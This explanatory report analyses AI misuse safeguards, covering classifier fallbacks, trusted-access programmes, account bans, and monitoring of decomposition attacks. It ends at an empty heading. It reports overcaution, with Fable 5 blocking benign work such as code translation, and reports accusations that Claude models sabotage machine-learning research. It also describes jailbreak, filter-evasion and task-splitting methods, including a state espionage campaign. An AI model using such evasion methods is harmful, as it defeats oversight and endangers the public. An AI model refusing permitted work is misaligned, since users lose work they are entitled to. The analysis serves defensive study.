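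Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let more dangerous requests through. Retraining can in principle avoid this by teaching the classifier to distinguish a question about a blood test from one about growing a virus. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report a miss rate. The 85% figure therefore shows that ordinary users gained a lot, but not whether security stayed the same.

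Anthropic has changed the safeguards several times:

| 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Fable 5 launches | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| July | New cyber classifier, after the government's temporary export controls | More harmless coding and debugging requests blocked |
| August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
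| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the November figures come from early testing. If the reductions compound, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did before September, and about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch. These are rough estimates because Anthropic measured the changes in different products and on different traffic.

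The number of blocks can also fall because the policy changed, rather than because the classifier became more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of September's improvement to allowing searches for vulnerabilities. Blocking a request that the old policy prohibited was not a classifier error, even if the new policy allows it.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than it would otherwise have used because the model was better at cyber tasks than Fable 5. In the company's tests, Fable 5.1 still blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Another language model classified which test sessions were purely defensive, so the comparison also depends on those classifications.

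### Complaints from users

Rob Patro, who writes genomics software, wanted to use Fable 5 on its first day to translate a program called salmon from C++ into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. He wrote detailed instructions and a testing plan, but the service immediately flagged the request and offered Opus 4.8 instead (Patro, 2026, *Fable is not a useful model*). Anthropic lists translating code into safer languages as a benign cyber task, so the more likely cause is the broad biology classifier, which may have been triggered just because salmon analyses RNA.

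Patro had already translated several similar programs with Opus models, so falling back to Opus 4.8 was tolerable, but it removed the reason to use Fable. The blocking also became a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, and some users reported sessions that stopped halfway through a task.

A fallback can affect more than one answer. Anthropic keeps the conversation on the Opus model until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger another fallback because the flagged request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers using the API have to set up fallback themselves, or a blocked request returns no answer.

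Blocking also made Fable 5 difficult to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that blocking lowered the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for those that went to Opus 4.8, or 22.0% overall. These figures imply that about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8, well above the rate for ordinary sessions.

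The article argues that testing the model without its classifiers wouldn't solve the problem, because the public can't use that version. But the two tests measure different things, and comparing them shows how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model, scored 60.9%. The safeguards probably account for most of the gap.

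Anthropic has mostly responded to complaints by saying that it expected these mistakes. A company representative told Fortune (Goldman, 2026) that Anthropic knew it would initially block some benign requests, but wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary policy, and the later reductions in blocking support it. It is less satisfying for researchers in virology or drug design, whose requests the public model still redirects.

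Another dispute concerned Fable 5's hidden limits on helping to develop rival AI models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should stop using it to develop AI and let everyone else continue. Within two days of launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these limits visible and show a notice whenever a request fell back.

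Complaints returned in November. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to "sabotage" machine-learning research and built a tool to send such work to competitors' models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research as it serves them, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. That answer may be honest, but users get no notice when they run into a skill limited in training, whereas they do when a classifier blocks a request.

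### Using identity when the text is not enough

A provider can use a trusted-access programme, which relaxes some safeguards for vetted customers, to treat a vaccine researcher differently from a weapon-maker who sends an identical request.

The threshold formula shows why this can work. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public who ask a certain virology question intends harm, compared with 1 in 10 million vetted scientists who ask it. If H is 100,000 times C, the provider should block anyone whose chance of being malicious exceeds about 1 in 100,000. It should therefore refuse the member of the public and answer the scientist, even though they sent the same prompt.

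Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for defenders and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Members of the life sciences program can use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, but restrictions on other subjects still apply. Earlier, in 2025, Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from its weapons classifiers. It checked whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. The last check helps guard against the theft of approved accounts.

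OpenAI has a similar programme for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, but it appears to be narrower. It is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. Anthropic's trusted-access programmes can also admit individuals. OpenAI concedes that its ordinary safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, so it has accepted much the same trade-off as Anthropic.

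Vetting takes time. Anthropic blocked professional biology on Fable 5 in June, and by the time it released Fable 5.1 in September, it had enrolled only the first participants in its life sciences programme. Access to Mythos 5.1 was then limited to a set of US organisations, so an equally careful laboratory in another country had to wait longer.

Checking an organisation also doesn't establish what everyone using its account intends. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. A provider that approved such a platform without checking its users would be trusting people it had never vetted. In another case, a researcher reportedly hid their location behind US-based servers and used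 an automatically generated account.

Even a thorough check can fail, because professionals sometimes misuse their positions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. Trusted access lowers the probability that a user is malicious, but a malicious user who passes vetting probably has more skill and better equipment than most attackers.

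Anthropic also offers its enterprise customers a more limited option, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos and doesn't require joining the Cyber Verification Program. The product scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. Customers get some of the stronger model's defensive value without being able to ask it for anything they like.

### What researchers have proved about complete prevention

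All these measures reduce failures, but three groups of researchers have each proved that, under certain assumptions, a provider can't prevent all of them.

Yotam Wolf and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), studied training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They scored text from −1 for the worst behaviour to 1 for the best. They assumed that a model's output is a mixture of two components, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a better-behaved one with weight 1 − α. Whatever the prompt, the bad component's average score must be no higher than a negative number, γ. Its text must also differ enough from the other component's that each sentence provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence, β, that it came from the bad component.

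The proof works much like Bayesian updating. A prompt made of text typical of the bad component shifts the model's predictions towards continuing in the same way. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are roughly

α / (1 − α) × e^(βn).

However small α is, the exponential eventually outgrows it. Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt can therefore bring the model's average score as close to γ as the attacker wants. If α is one in a million and β is 0.5, the odds become even after about 28 sentences and reach 99 to 1 after about 37. Training that makes the bad component another thousand times rarer would add only about 14 sentences.

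The theorem shows that the prompt exists, but not that an attacker could find it in a reasonable time. Real models may not divide neatly into two components, and a limit on prompt length could rule out the prompts that the proof requires. The theorem also doesn't account for external filters. It doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely, so that α is zero, which is one argument for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Limiting a skill in training, as Anthropic did with AI research, is a step in that direction, but the theorem still applies unless the skill is removed entirely.

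In *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023), David Glukhov and colleagues asked whether a filter can always decide if a text has a forbidden meaning. One of their arguments concerns models that write computer programs. It relies on Rice's theorem (1953), according to which no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour.

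No filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will do something forbidden. For any program A, one can write a program B that runs A and then, if A finishes, does something forbidden. To judge B, a perfect filter would have to work out whether A finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for every program.

Glukhov and colleagues also argued that if a model can follow instructions to rewrite its output in a code that the user can reverse, a filter that sees only the coded text may be unable to recover its meaning. The third argument is that an attacker can ask for pieces that are each acceptable and assemble the forbidden answer afterwards, so a filter that judges each piece alone will find nothing to block. Catching this requires comparing requests, which is harder if the attacker spreads them over accounts that nobody can link.

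These arguments leave several defences possible. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is always right, but a filter can still stop every harmful program by blocking any program it can't prove safe. This is an extreme safety margin, and it would block many harmless programs too. The theorem covers programs of any length, so it does not strictly apply to commercial services, which limit the length of prompts and answers. A provider could also refuse to return text that its filter can't read, or allow only answers from an approved list. Each option makes the service less useful. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, which supports controls on who has access.

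Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch and colleagues accounted for limits on computing power in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). They assumed that the filter does less computation than the model it protects and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a problem that is quick to create but takes at least a certain amount of time to solve, even with many computers running in parallel.

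Their proof constructs a model that can find a puzzle hidden in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt, solve it, and follow the instruction inside. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, it would reveal something about the puzzle's contents without the required work, which the proof assumes is impossible. The filter must therefore either let the harmful prompts through or block innocent ones too. Ball and colleagues also found a setting in which filtering a model's outputs is computationally intractable.

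They proved that such models exist, but not that every commercial model is one of them. However, in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues exploited the underlying weakness, the difference in computing power between filters and models, to jailbreak the chat services of Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral.

The proof about prompts does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, though running one could double the cost of the service. It also does not cover a filter that reads the model's internal activity. If a model has to decode a disguised request before answering it, a probe of that activity may be able to detect the request once the model has decoded it. Anthropic's use of probes is therefore a sensible response to this kind of attack, although a simple probe is not guaranteed to recognise every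 harmful request.

### Whether the cryptographic assumption still holds

Results from late 2026 overturned several assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, so we should check whether time-lock puzzles are still secure. The standard construction, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, requires the solver to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number N. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help much. The puzzle's maker knows the prime factors of N and can use them to take a shortcut. The construction is therefore secure only if N is hard to factor and there is no other shortcut.

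*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, requires exponential time. The refutation does not make 3-SAT easy enough to break cryptography. An algorithm that took 2^(n / log₂ n) steps would also refute the hypothesis, but it would need about 2^750 steps for a problem with 10,000 variables, far more than any computer could perform. Mathematicians have also known for decades how to factor numbers in less than exponential time, and cryptographers choose numbers large enough to account for those methods.

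The same month, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two assumptions about problems that computers can already solve fairly quickly, by reducing the exponents in the running times from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. The repeated-squaring puzzle relies on neither problem, so this result doesn't break it either.

Unpublished results leave more doubt. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses that their models had found. They consider these weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check whether any of them affects factoring or repeated squaring. The published results don't refute the assumption behind the proof by Ball and colleagues, but that assumption remains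 unproved.

If someone broke time-lock puzzles, this proof would fail, but that wouldn't make filters reliable. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues and the argument from Rice's theorem don't use cryptography. An attacker could also still use any disguise that a model can interpret better than its filter can.

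## Detecting attackers across many requests

Attackers usually fail many times before they disguise a request well enough to get it past a filter. If the provider judges every exchange separately, they can keep trying as often as they like. If it keeps records, it can compare the failed attempts and may catch the attackers before an attempt succeeds.

### A cheap but conspicuous attack

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that had beaten two leading filters, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attacker only needs to see whether the system blocks each input, and the attack produces universal jailbreaks. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* gives the costs and results but omits some details of the method and all of the attack text. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

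| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's prompt classifier for GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Approximate cost | $330 | $210 |
| Cost per 1,000 queries | $0.50 | $0.26 |
| Average score of the answers | 68% | 75.6% |
| Score with the best of 50 tries per question | 80.4% | 94.3% |

AISI tested with questions about biological misuse that were not used in the search, and scored the answers by checking for specific technical details. The Anthropic scores reflect some basic extra prompting, without which the average was 25.5%.

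These prices don't reflect two major obstacles, development time and account bans. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it notes that so many flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account.

A skilled person spends more but sends fewer queries, which attracts less attention. In Anthropic's tests of its exchange classifier, the one attack that got all eight answers took 100 hours to find. If the attacker sent one prompt a minute and charged $100 an hour, the search would have cost $10,000 in labour and used 6,000 queries, less than 1% as many as AISI's attack on Anthropic. Both rates are guesses, and the estimate excludes searches that failed.

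### What bans add to the price

Suppose a classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries, the provider closes an account after 20 flags, and each new account costs the attacker $2. The attacker would then get 330,000 flags and use up 16,500 accounts. Those accounts would cost $33,000, which is 100 times what AISI paid for the queries.

All three assumptions are invented, so it helps to see how much they matter. The cost of accounts is

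queries × share flagged × price per account / flags allowed per account.

| Flags allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $50 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 66,000 | $132,000 | $3,300,000 |
| 20 | 16,500 | $33,000 | $825,000 |
| 100 | 3,300 | $6,600 | $165,000 |

A government could afford most of these sums. The number of accounts may be the greater obstacle, since opening 16,500 of them at one a minute, day and night, would take more than 11 days. Anyone who compared the accounts would also find it odd that thousands of new ones each collect 20 flags and then stop sending requests.

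Bans are much less effective against a skilled human attacker. If the classifier flags half of their 6,000 queries, they lose 150 accounts, which adds $300 to a $10,000 search. On these assumptions, a strict ban policy makes a human attack cheaper than an automated one, and a provider that relies on counting flags should expect its remaining attackers to be slower and more careful.

Counting flags can also lead a provider to punish honest users. At the 0.05% rate at which Anthropic's final system flagged real traffic, someone who sends 1,000 exchanges a month would take more than three years to collect 20 flags. A virologist who sends the same number but triggers the classifier 5% of the time would collect 20 in about 12 days. A homework app that sends 100,000 exchanges a day would collect 20 in about 10 hours, even at the 0.05% rate. A provider therefore has to weigh the seriousness of the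 flags and the account's traffic, and probably needs a person to review the account before banning a paying customer.

### Comparing requests

AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which means looking for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. The simplest method is to count each account's flagged exchanges. If flags fell on ordinary users at random, about 1 in 5,800 accounts that sent 1,000 exchanges would collect five or more. In practice, flags fall mostly on people who work in sensitive subjects, so the count is more useful for choosing accounts to examine than for proving that someone is an attacker.

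An attacker can keep every account below the limit, so the provider also tries to work out which accounts are run by the same attacker. Such accounts may share a payment card, a device or a network address, or become active at the same times. Five flags on one account are unremarkable, but a hundred such accounts paid for with the same card would be alarming.

If the accounts have no obvious connection, the provider can compare the requests themselves. Software converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups similar embeddings into clusters. Thousands of slight variations on one prompt should form a tight cluster even if they come from different accounts.

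Much of this detection can happen after the model has answered. A slower model can review the day's clusters of requests, and investigators can examine the worst and ban the accounts behind them. Even a late ban can interrupt an attacker's search for a jailbreak. An attacker who needs 660,000 queries and sends 100,000 a day will face six daily reviews before finishing.

### Harmless pieces of a harmful task

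Some attackers trigger too few flags to be detected. They use decomposition, a tactic described by Glukhov and colleagues in which the attacker makes acceptable requests and combines the answers. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question no sensible filter would block.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much decomposition helps an attacker who has two models, a weak one with no safeguards and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits up a question, sends the pieces to the strong model and works out a final answer from the replies. The test required questions that the weak model gets wrong and well-guarded models refuse. Only about 1% of the generated questions passed every check, leaving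 50 multiple-choice biology questions.

When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of these questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was easier to jailbreak, decomposition did about as well as the best jailbreak (65.6% versus 67.3%). Decomposition seems most useful against the models that best resist jailbreaks. However, some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and choosing the right option is much easier than doing the laboratory work.

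Decomposed prompts are also harder to detect than jailbreaks. The researchers measured detection by the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decomposed prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

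Brown and colleagues then tried judging users instead of prompts. Their defence keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts each account has ever sent, and a larger model reads them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, because an attacker can push a harmful prompt out of a list of recent requests by sending harmless ones. But attackers who mixed in enough harmless requests still made the defence flag many more innocent users.

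This defence works only if all of an attacker's requests come from one account. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could switch accounts, but argue that doing so costs money and may look unusual. They suggest that providers could make throwaway accounts harder to get, for example with identity checks like those banks perform.

### Finding one attacker behind several accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, dropped the assumption that an attacker uses a single account. It tested an attack in which an open-weight model plans a hacking exercise and gives small, ordinary-looking jobs to separate GPT-5.2 agents. The planner solved none of a set of hard exercises alone, but 37–40% of them with the agents' help. A monitor that read each agent's work separately caught this attack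 only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

Their own monitor works on live traffic in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system computes the request's embedding and adds it to the nearest existing cluster, or starts a new cluster if nothing is close enough.
3. If the request is suspicious, or its cluster has gathered enough moderately suspicious requests from other sessions, the system collects the worst of them.
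4. A language model reads these together and decides whether to allow the new request.

Comparing a request with a summary of each cluster takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. About 99% of requests never reach the last step and are hardly delayed.

The new monitor caught somewhat more attacks than the ordinary one. When the researchers mixed 100 harmless conversations with each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%, with each refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. With only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% and the ordinary one caught 75% at a similar refusal rate.

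Real services have far more harmless traffic than either test had. At the 1.47% rate, a provider with 10 million harmless conversations would interrupt 147,000 of them. That rate is about 30 times the rate at which Anthropic's final filter flagged exchanges. A monitor this imprecise would be more useful for choosing what investigators read than for refusing requests automatically. The judge was an old, small model, so a provider could presumably do better.

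The most encouraging result came from two months of red teaming, in which six people who could see the monitor's scores and clusters made more than 100,000 attacks through 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt after switching accounts. It flagged attempts more often when there had been more related activity in other sessions. This is good evidence for AISI's advice, since any automated search is likely to produce similar patterns of related prompts.

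### When the provider can't link the accounts

A careful attacker might leave no such trail. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues asked what a provider can do if it can't connect the attacker's accounts.

Their model distinguishes visible groups from access coalitions. A visible group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example because they come from one account. An access coalition is the person or group that ends up with a set of answers. If one attacker uses four accounts that the provider can't connect, the requests form four visible groups, but the attacker is only one coalition.

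Three new accounts might each ask for a different piece of code, and the three pieces together would make a hacking tool. The accounts could belong to three programmers who each need one piece for their jobs, or to one attacker who will join the pieces together. If the requests, timings and accounts are the same in both cases, any monitor must treat them the same way. Examining the model's answers or activations doesn't help, because the model computes them from the same requests.

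Sun and colleagues proved how much this costs. Assume that attackers get one attempt at each piece and that the provider can't distinguish them from honest users who want the same piece. The lowest attack success rate the provider can achieve is then

max(0, 1 − B / D),

where B is the average number of harmless requests it is willing to block and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Suppose a task needs four pieces, and ten honest users want the least popular one. The provider can stop the attack by blocking everyone who asks for that piece, so D is 10. If it will block only one honest user on average, the best it can do is to block them all one time in ten, and the attack succeeds 90% of the time.

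The provider does much better if honest users keep returning under accounts it recognises while attackers always arrive under new ones. It can then block newcomers who ask for a critical piece. In the most favourable arrangement tested, this stopped every attack and blocked only 0.8% of harmless requests for the same pieces. But when attackers could retry and the provider could block at most 1% of harmless requests, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen. An attacker can also learn from each block which kinds of request get through, while the provider never finds out whether it blocked an attacker or an honest user.

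### Testing monitors on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues built 91 small programming tasks with harmful purposes to see how real monitors compare with these limits. They ran the tasks only in an isolated test environment. Commercial models refused each task when asked for the whole thing, and the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone. But a commercial model would supply every piece when asked for it separately. The tasks need 365 pieces, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces.

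If nothing about the accounts distinguished attackers from honest users, stopping every attack on this collection would require blocking at least 1,998 of the harmless requests, or 17.5%. The formula implies that a perfect monitor limited to blocking 1% of harmless requests would still let about 94% of attacks succeed.

The researchers compared ten policies, including no defence and several monitors adapted from earlier studies. Each policy could block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table shows some of the results when attackers had one attempt, along with those for a hypothetical monitor that knows who will combine the answers.

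| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests for the same pieces blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues (2026) | 100% | 0% |
| Judging each request with a summary of earlier ones | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Matching requests to a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% (over the limit) |
| Perfect knowledge of the pieces, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% (over the limit) |
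| Knowing who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

On types of task that were new to the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 100% by the second under every policy within the limits.

The monitors failed because they had no information about where the answers would go. Five of the eight realistic ones could still distinguish requests for the pieces from unrelated requests almost perfectly. The clustering result is a weak test of the original design, however, because the adapted version was set so cautiously that it blocked nothing.

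Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs information or controls beyond the requests themselves. It could link identities more reliably, make new accounts expensive, or limit how many requests a new user can send. Users could each prove that they are a single verified person without revealing who they are. A provider could also control what people do with the answers, for instance by running generated code only inside a sandbox. The trusted-access programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI already apply some of these ideas to the most sensitive work.

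### How realistic the assumptions are

The most important assumption is that an attacker can get accounts that nobody can link to each other. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers a major AI-led cyberattack* mentions a separate case in which three AI labs used thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, generating millions of exchanges. A well-funded group can clearly get many accounts, but someone must eventually have linked these ones in order to count them.

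A decomposition attack needs far fewer accounts. The tasks in the benchmark have about four pieces each, so an attacker could use a new account for every piece and spend $8 per task at the $2 price assumed earlier. Even at $50 per account, a task would cost only $200. Raising the price of accounts would therefore make AISI's automated search unaffordable long before it deterred this attacker. It must also be easier to keep four accounts from being linked than 16,500.

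Other assumptions favour the attacker. The researchers kept only tasks that could be split into acceptable pieces. Of the 491 tasks that entered the final procedure, 262 passed, and most of the others failed because their pieces didn't work or didn't fit together. An attacker would have the same problem, and many harmful projects may include a step that a filter would recognise on its own. A laboratory project also differs from a small programming task because the attacker has to return with new questions when something goes wrong, which gives the provider more requests to connect.

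The 1% limit is also a choice, and it applies only to people who want the same pieces as an attacker. If they send 0.1% of all traffic, blocking 17.5% of their requests would affect less than 0.02% of the total. Anthropic accepted blocking a much larger share when it blocked nearly all biology questions at the launch of Fable 5. The difficulty is knowing which pieces to block. The researchers had a fixed list of 365, but a real provider faces an unlimited number of harmful tasks, many of which use pieces as common as reading a file or checking a password.

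The theorem is therefore convincing about what a monitor can't learn from requests alone. But the success rates near 100% come from small tasks that split neatly, so they aren't a good estimate of the chance that a real campaign would escape detection.

### An espionage campaign

Anthropic detected one campaign that began with ordinary-looking requests. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

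The operators used a role-play jailbreak, telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each intrusion into jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Separate instances of Claude carried out these jobs without seeing the whole plan. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, but Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

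Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and says it could do so because the attack was sustained. At its busiest, the software made several requests a second, faster than any human user could. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they found them and notified victims and the authorities. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

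The attackers got past the checks on single requests by decomposing their task, but they couldn't hide the amount of work involved in breaking into 30 organisations. Detection came too late for the organisations they had already entered. The case doesn't settle whether monitoring works against accounts that can't be linked to each other, because Anthropic didn't specify how the group divided its activity between identities, as Brown and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 study.

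Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals and lone individuals have since adopted the same way of working. In one case, attackers stole a company's API key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Stolen keys are a problem for any monitoring that relies on an account's history, because the attacker inherits the owner's good record. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards but are also newer, so attackers had less time to try misusing them.

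Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. Enforcement is therefore routine, but the share of attackers it catches is unknown because nobody can count the campaigns that Anthropic missed. Patient campaigns are probably over-represented among those.

### Keeping records that customers want deleted

All of this monitoring requires the provider to keep requests long enough to compare them. But many businesses have bought zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after processing them. A hospital may want this for patient records, and a law firm for privileged documents.

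The 30-day retention that Anthropic required for Fable 5 applied even to these customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples of attacks that only become visible across many requests: a jailbreaker sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, and a long espionage or extortion campaign. The policy did not affect people on ordinary chat plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

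Anthropic tried to limit the loss of privacy. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can look at anything an automated system flags, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. The company deletes the data after 30 days, except for data it has flagged or must keep by law.

Keeping logs for 30 days is also a compromise for security. An attacker who needs answers to 20 questions could ask one every 31 days, and no two of the requests would ever be in the log together, although the attack would take more than a year and a half. A provider could catch some of these attackers by keeping a small record for longer, such as the number and type of flags on each account, without keeping the conversations.

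Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many companies objected to the policy anyway. In September, alongside Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

Anthropic's system lets a customer store its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Automated software examines a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the software sends any warning straight to the customer, whose staff investigate it, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity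 without retaining your data*, adds that the warnings contain no prompts or responses. The system entered public beta in November.

This should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its API key or an employee is trying to write malware, and its security team can judge the evidence better than an outsider. But if the customer is a front company for an attacker, the warning would go to the attacker. Anthropic limits that risk by deciding which organisations are eligible, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic. Storing each customer's records separately could also make it harder to notice one attacker working through several customers, and the monitors in the 2026 studies depend on links of that kind.

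Anthropic still kept conversations with the Fable models for at least 30 days by default in November, according to its *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can temporarily use the models with zero retention for their own internal applications until they move to the new system. Until then, Anthropic has no stored conversations from those customers to compare, so a patient attacker with one of their API keys mainly has to get past the filters that judge requests as they arrive.

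## Testing the defences and putting a price on breaking them

A company can describe the strength of its safeguards as a percentage, a number of hours or a sum of money. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

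Suppose a tester replays 1,000 recorded jailbreaks against a filter and 10 get through, a success rate of 1% on this fixed set. A skilled attacker then studies those 10 and, after 20 hours and $500 of queries, has a method that gets 90% of new requests past the same filter.

A fixed test is cheap and repeatable, so it is good for checking whether a new version has got worse. SecureBio used benchmark requests in this way when it found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. A test with attackers who adapt is closer to a real attack. The effort an attack takes can be reported in hours, which measure skilled labour, or in dollars, which often cover only the queries. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost $330 in queries but took months to develop.

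### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than a fixed set of test attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

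Two of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection by marking or repeating the trusted instructions. A standard collection of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence, RPO, adds to the prompt a protective text that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

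Fixed tests are easy to pass because their attacks were written to beat other systems, and a developer can tune a defence until it stops every attack in the test. Security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows how the defence works and will look for a way around it.

The success rates above 90% don't predict what would happen to a commercial service. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some methods, access to the model's internals, to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They also tested each defence alone, while commercial providers use several together. But their results are a good reason to give little weight to a near-zero success rate measured with an old list of attacks.

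### Hours of expert work

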